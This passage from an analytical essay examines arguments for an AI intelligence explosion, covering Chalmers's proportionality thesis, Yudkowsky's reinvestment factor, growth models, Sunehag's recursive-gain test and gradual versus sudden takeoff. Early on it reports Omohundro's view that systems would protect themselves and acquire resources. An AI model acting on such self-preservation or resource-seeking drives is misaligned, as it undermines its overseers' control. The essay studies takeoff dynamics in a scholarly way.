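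Omohundro also tries to extend the premise to systems that don't yet choose by expected utility. He imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel for no gain. A system that finds such a loop in its own preferences has reason to remove it. Omohundro argues that removing every such weakness would leave a system that behaves like the rational agent of economics, whatever its original design.

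Evolution removes only the weaknesses that matter in the surroundings a species has lived in. For example, Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and the bird came back every day for a month. A self-improving system could look for such weaknesses in advance. This is a good reason to expect it to fix some of them, although it assumes the system already notices waste and cares about it.

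Much of the behavior Omohundro expects from these systems has little to do with designing AI. He thinks they would use resources more efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and look for new ways to reach their goals. Efficiency includes moving resources between a system's parts until an extra unit would help equally in any of them. If the delivery agent gets more from an extra minute of traffic forecasting than from an extra minute of route planning, it should shift time to forecasting. That would serve its goal without making it better at making the next round of changes.

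Premise 1 could instead mean that almost any system has reason to become more capable in general. That reading is closer to the conclusion, but it is no longer nearly true by definition. The delivery agent, for example, had no reason to retrain on logic puzzles when it could study the firm's dispatch records.

### From one improvement to a sequence

Premise 2 is already true for modest gains, since coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have rewritten themselves and scored higher on fresh tests. A takeoff requires a long series of such gains. Chalmers argues for one in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine more intelligent than any human, and it is therefore better than humans at designing machines, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself.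 The same reasoning applies to the new machine, so if each machine does what it can, we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

The comparison with humans is complicated because laboratories with hundreds of researchers and a great deal of computing power design modern AI systems. A machine slightly more intelligent than any one of those researchers might still be a worse designer than the laboratory. A sequence can also keep rising forever without rising far, as the numbers below show.

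The argument also assumes that more intelligent systems are better designers. Chalmers states this assumption as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a system that gets better also gets better at making AI.

Chalmers acknowledges several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% increase in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or intelligence might not correlate with design skill. The delivery agent is an extreme case of the last, because it became more punctual without needing to become more intelligent. To apply the thesis to a system that has improved at its own goal, one would first have to show that the system had become more intelligent. Most of this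 difficulty disappears for a system whose goal is to design better AI, because the same gain counts in lines 1, 2 and 3.

### What the numbers do

Suppose a system gets better at making AI, and let its starting ability be 1. How that ability changes depends on the size of each gain and how long each round of improvement takes.

| Gain in each round | Time for each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 25%, 12.5% and so on | Any | Levels off near 2.4 |
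| 50% every time | One year | About 58 after ten years |
| 50% every time | One year, then half as long each time | About 58 in just under two years, and no upper limit before the two years are up |

In the first row, the system reaches 1.5, then 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875, then about 2.11. Every version is better than the one before and helps to produce the next, but none reaches 2.4. This sequence satisfies Chalmers's description of ever more intelligent machines, but it would not be an explosion. In the last row, the rounds take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, so an endless series of 50% gains takes only two years in total.

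The choice between percentages and points also matters. In a later wording of the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. If δ is 10 points on a scale that starts at 100, intelligence reaches 200 after ten generations and 600 after 50. If δ is 10%, it reaches 259 after ten generations and about 11,700 after 50. The thesis can therefore imply steady or exponential growth, depending on the scale of intelligence, and there is no agreed scale.

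In a direct test, researchers would give the same resources to two systems, one 10% more intelligent than the other, and compare the successors they design. They would then have to repeat this over several generations. The *Hyperagents* experiments are some evidence that the skill of improving AI can itself improve, but they don't show proportionate gains from one generation to the next.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

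Yudkowsky treats the same gap as a question about investment. An AI can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. It can then do more cognitive work and reinvest part of that work. He counts buying server time and building a better chip factory as investments, but the working definition excludes both. A system could therefore take off in his sense mainly through its purchases, while improving itself only slightly under the working definition.

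To explain the question, Yudkowsky describes the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Yudkowsky uses *k* as shorthand for three views about AI, though he doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

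On the view he calls an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because most problems are so hard that each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last. An AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself then gets back only about log(*w*). With a million units, it gets back about 14. Reinvesting those 14 along with the original million raises the next return by only about 0.00001.

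With *k* slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up as AI does more of the work, but no single AI accounts for much of it. With *k* far above 1, an AI uses its discoveries to enlarge, speed up or redesign its own mind, which people have never been able to do. Yudkowsky thinks its growth should then be much steeper than anything in human history.

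Chess is one of several places he looks for evidence. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program a linear increase in how many moves ahead it can search, and this seems to produce a linear increase in its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. This looks like support for a fizzle, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published in August by the research organisation Forethought, points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points, say, it also multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.5, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. The chess record has little bearing on premise 3 on either scale, because a chess program that wins more games is no better at writing chess programs.

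Human evolution seems to suggest the opposite. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to produce. Yudkowsky calls this an oversimplification, though he thinks a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. This comparison is evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind, but it can't show whether a better mind makes the next improvement easier, because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains.

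To estimate *k* for AI, researchers would have to measure both parts of the loop: how much a given amount of research improves an AI system, and how much the improved system then adds to research. Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down its curve for the returns and say which past observations would have refuted it. He also suggests setting aside what an AI would want and asking how fast it could improve if it tried. That separates premise 3 from premise 1. An AI with no wish to improve could still take part in a takeoff if its makers directed it to do AI research.

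### How long each round takes

The value of *k* alone doesn't determine how fast anything grows. In the Chicago pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team time to watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

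For AI, the corresponding quantity is the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that it matters more than most recent models allow. Those models usually treat growth as continuous:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*r*

*A* is the system's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, *c* sets the overall pace and *r* describes the returns. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real system to get there. Something the model leaves out must have begun to limit growth by that date.

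One way to get a value for *r* is to let *A* stand for how efficiently AI uses computers. Suppose AI does research as well as people do, and the stock of computers is fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers. In this model:

*r* = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and the model predicts a singularity. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, *r* is 0.8. The paper says the singularity is really an explosion of labour, because it produces ever more researchers without making any of them more intelligent.

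Let *c* be 1 a year and *A* start at 1. After five years, *A* is 32 if *r* is 0.8, 148 if *r* is 1, and infinite if *r* is 1.2. But in the continuous equation, every tiny gain starts to produce further gains at once. Suppose instead that a new version arrives once a year and gains *A*^1.2 over the last one. After five years, *A* is about 76. It eventually outgrows every exponential, but it is finite on every date, because only a finite number of finite gains have been made by then. This is true however large the gains are, as long as every round takes at least some fixed minimum time.

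The paper proves that, when improvement comes in rounds, a singularity occurs if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and the gains add up without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on meet the condition on time, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on do not. The second series takes 12,367 rounds to pass ten years, yet its total still grows without limit. A system that gains a little less each round can have a singularity if its rounds shorten fast enough and its gains still add up without limit. If the rounds shorten too slowly, there will be no singularity even if the gains grow astronomically.

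Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, gave an early example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI becomes able to do all the work of keeping this up. When speed next doubles, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. Together, the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to make and install the chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which brings speed to 32 times its starting level after 46.5 months. From then on, speed doubles once a month. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model, it is 64 times the starting level. A year later, it is about 260,000 times the starting level. The minimum removes the singularity, but the growth would still be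 enormous unless the doublings stopped.

Some minimum seems very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and preparing and training a better model takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffold around the same model would probably soon run out of useful changes. The delivery agent is in this position when it repeatedly edits its prompt without retraining.

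*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests a takeoff in phases. At first, growth is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off when the system nears some limit of its hardware, algorithms or data. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, had already called growth that keeps speeding up without reaching infinity a "Type I" growth explosion and reserved "Type II" for a true singularity. The Forethought paper adds a reason to treat the Type I explosion as the normal case.

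The paper also warns against inferring a coming singularity from a growth curve. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would suggest a coming singularity under many recent models. But the growth rate can keep rising like this forever without a singularity. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether one will occur, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached yet. The paper recommends that laboratories report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

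### Explosions that end at 100%

The working definition complicates the argument because some goals leave no room for an explosion. If 60% of parcels now arrive on time, the delivery agent can do at most 1.67 times as well. But the same goal can also be measured by the average number of parcels the agent handles for each late one, which has no maximum. This number is 2.5 when 60% of parcels arrive on time and 1,000 when 99.9% do. It rises toward infinity as the on-time rate approaches 100%, so a graph of it would look like an intelligence explosion even though the only change was that parcels had stopped arriving late.

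*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this kind of result with a problem in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates. The paper suggests that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, might behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system did the tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability, but the system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn.

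An argument about takeoff can extrapolate from the rate at which a system gets better at its goal only if the goal is open-ended, like making paper clips or designing better AI, and the measure tracks progress that could continue. Even then, the extrapolation covers only one kind of ability, while the takeoff argument reaches a conclusion about capability across many tasks. That conclusion requires a further argument that skill at designing AI leads to systems that are good at most other things. This is fairly plausible, since people build general systems on purpose, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

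### A test for improvements that build on each other

Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, turns premise 3 into a checkable criterion in *From Grind to Grasp*. The paper measures ability by the work needed to reach a result. If two systems reach the same result, the one that needs less work has the better "grasp" of the task, while the other gets there by "grind". Producing a better system is also a task, so one can ask how well a system grasps it.

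A round of improvement shows *positive recursive gain* if it meets two conditions. First, the older system must have helped to produce its successor, in the sense that changing some part of the older system would have changed how the successor came about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. The evaluator, the boundary of the system and the way of counting work must stay the same throughout.

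Suppose the first version of the delivery agent uses 1,000 hours of computing to find a change that cuts late parcels by a tenth. The second version needs 800 hours to cut the remaining late parcels by another tenth, and the third needs 600. This sequence meets the criterion. If the second version had needed 1,200 hours, the agent would still have delivered more parcels on time, but there would have been no recursive gain. Each improvement is measured against the system that made the change, because a fixed level, such as 80%, gets easier to reach anyway as the agent approaches it.

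Sunehag gives a small example in which the gains are real. A program searches for words in an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so later searches start from a shorter list. Over a chosen series of requests, each round takes less work than the last. If the first division made in a round is undone, the next round takes as much work as that round did, which confirms that the savings came from the program's own earlier work.

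This is much closer to what a takeoff requires than a rising score on the system's goal, and it is close to the meaning of "recursive" adopted earlier. But meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee a takeoff. The hours per improvement could fall from 1,000 to 900, then 850, then 825, and never go below 800. Sunehag also points out that a system that starts at 1,000 whole steps of work can cut that number at most 999 times. After that, it can continue only by making larger improvements or changing what information it receives.

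Progress can also speed up while the criterion fails. Suppose each new improvement takes 20% more work than the last, but the number of researchers and AI agents doubles each time. Each improvement then takes 60% as long as the one before. Something like this has been common in the history of technology. Sunehag cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen across many industries while the progress from each unit of effort had fallen.

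Replacing human work with machine work can have the same effect. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 2,000 hours of machine time. A laboratory that can supply 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 machine-hours a day needs at least ten days, because researcher time is the bottleneck. With better AI, the next improvement takes 400 researcher-hours and 5,000 machine-hours. The laboratory now needs only five days, although it uses two and a half times as much machine time. Sunehag recommends counting the two kinds of work separately, because a single total might not show which one has fallen.

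METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast doesn't show whether the company would meet the criterion. That would require comparing the work needed for similar improvements before and after each new model, with both models given the same resources. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading laboratory. "Similar" would also be hard to define, because the easiest improvements have usually already been made by the time the next model arrives.

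### McDermott's theorem

To get beyond human-level AI, Chalmers relies on "extendible methods", which are ways of making AI that people or machines can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, a reference entry on his argument, gives programming as a possible example, since all known software seems improvable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) attacked the idea that improvement can continue at all, arguing in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods unless P = NP.

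P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved whether the two are the same, but most computer scientists believe they are not. If the two differ, McDermott's theorem implies that nothing drives Chalmers's sequence of machines.

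Deliveries show how much this depends on what counts as improvement. A van with 29 stops to make from one depot could take any of about 4.4 × 10³⁰ round trips. A program can quickly check whether a given route is shorter than 100 kilometres. But unless P = NP, no program can quickly determine, for every possible map and any number of stops, whether such a route exists. The delivery agent only has to find good routes in one city, though, and better software can clearly help with that.

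The P versus NP question concerns how difficulty grows as problems get arbitrarily large. A theorem that depends on the answer threatens the claim that AI can improve without limit on problems of every size, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI could become 58 times better at a finite range of tasks, which might be more than enough for a takeoff. The working definition requires even less than that, only a substantial gain toward the goal the system already has.

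Yudkowsky gives a similar reply to Matt Mahoney's strict definition, on which a system improves itself only if the shortest program that could reproduce it gets longer. In an isolated system that runs by fixed rules, this length provably grows only with the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepts the proof but thinks it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion. To rule one out, someone would have to show that inventing powerful technology requires this particular kind of growth, and he thinks it plainly does not. Hard problems may still be a good reason to expect diminishing returns, as the fizzle view does, but that depends on rates of improvement, which can't be settled by proving that no perfect method exists.

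### Gradual automation instead of a threshold

The comparison with a nuclear pile suggests that AI research will reach a critical point after which it no longer needs people. On a rival view, there is no such point. AI will probably become good at improving AI at about the same time as it becomes good at other skilled work, and by then it will have been helping for years. Coding tools speed up engineers a little, then a lot, and later systems run experiments while people still choose the projects. On this view, returns rise above the critical level long before takeoff, while progress is still slow by human standards, and the best way to predict what comes next is to extend the trend.

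Supporters of this view accept that improvements build on each other (premise 3), but they expect the loop to run through whole laboratories and markets, with rival firms adopting each other's ideas. As in Drexler's account, no single system has to improve itself, so the working definition might apply to very little of what happens.

Cunningham quotes the economist Charles Jones on one reason to expect gradual change. Jones argues that "weak links", the parts of a process that machines can't yet do, hold back growth until nearly all of them are gone. Suppose research is a series of tasks that must be done in order, and AI does its share instantly. If AI can do half the tasks, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. AI's share can rise smoothly while the last few tasks produce most of the speedup, so a gradual process could still feel sudden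 near the end.

Those who expect a sudden jump reply that science often moves in jumps. The human brain can do physics, biology and economics, though it evolved for none of them, and most of the sciences appeared within a few centuries. An AI that could do one science well might soon do them all, and use what it learned in one to advance another. They also point to the board game Go, in which programs went from never having beaten a professional to far better than any human in about two years. Those who expect gradual change answer that few companies were competing to build Go programs, and that when many companies compete, there are fewer large gains left for anyone to find at once.

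The Go example supports fast progress, but it is odd evidence that self-improvement causes it. People designed the new programs, and the jump came from a better architecture and training method. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff have since said that it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, and that they probably used to confuse the threshold for recursive self-improvement with other thresholds. If they are right that takeoff doesn't depend on it, the takeoff argument's conclusion could be true even if premise 3 is false.

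So far, events fit the gradual view better. AI systems write code much as people do, using the same tools, and METR's staff found that they were mostly helping human researchers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who believed in a threshold would also expect a slow start. The two views differ on what happens once people are no longer needed for the remaining tasks, and no laboratory has reached that stage.

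Gradual change could still be very fast. In a definition that Cunningham quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. In AI research, a steady tenfold speed-up, without any explosion, would produce a decade of progress at the human pace every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts that as dangerously fast.
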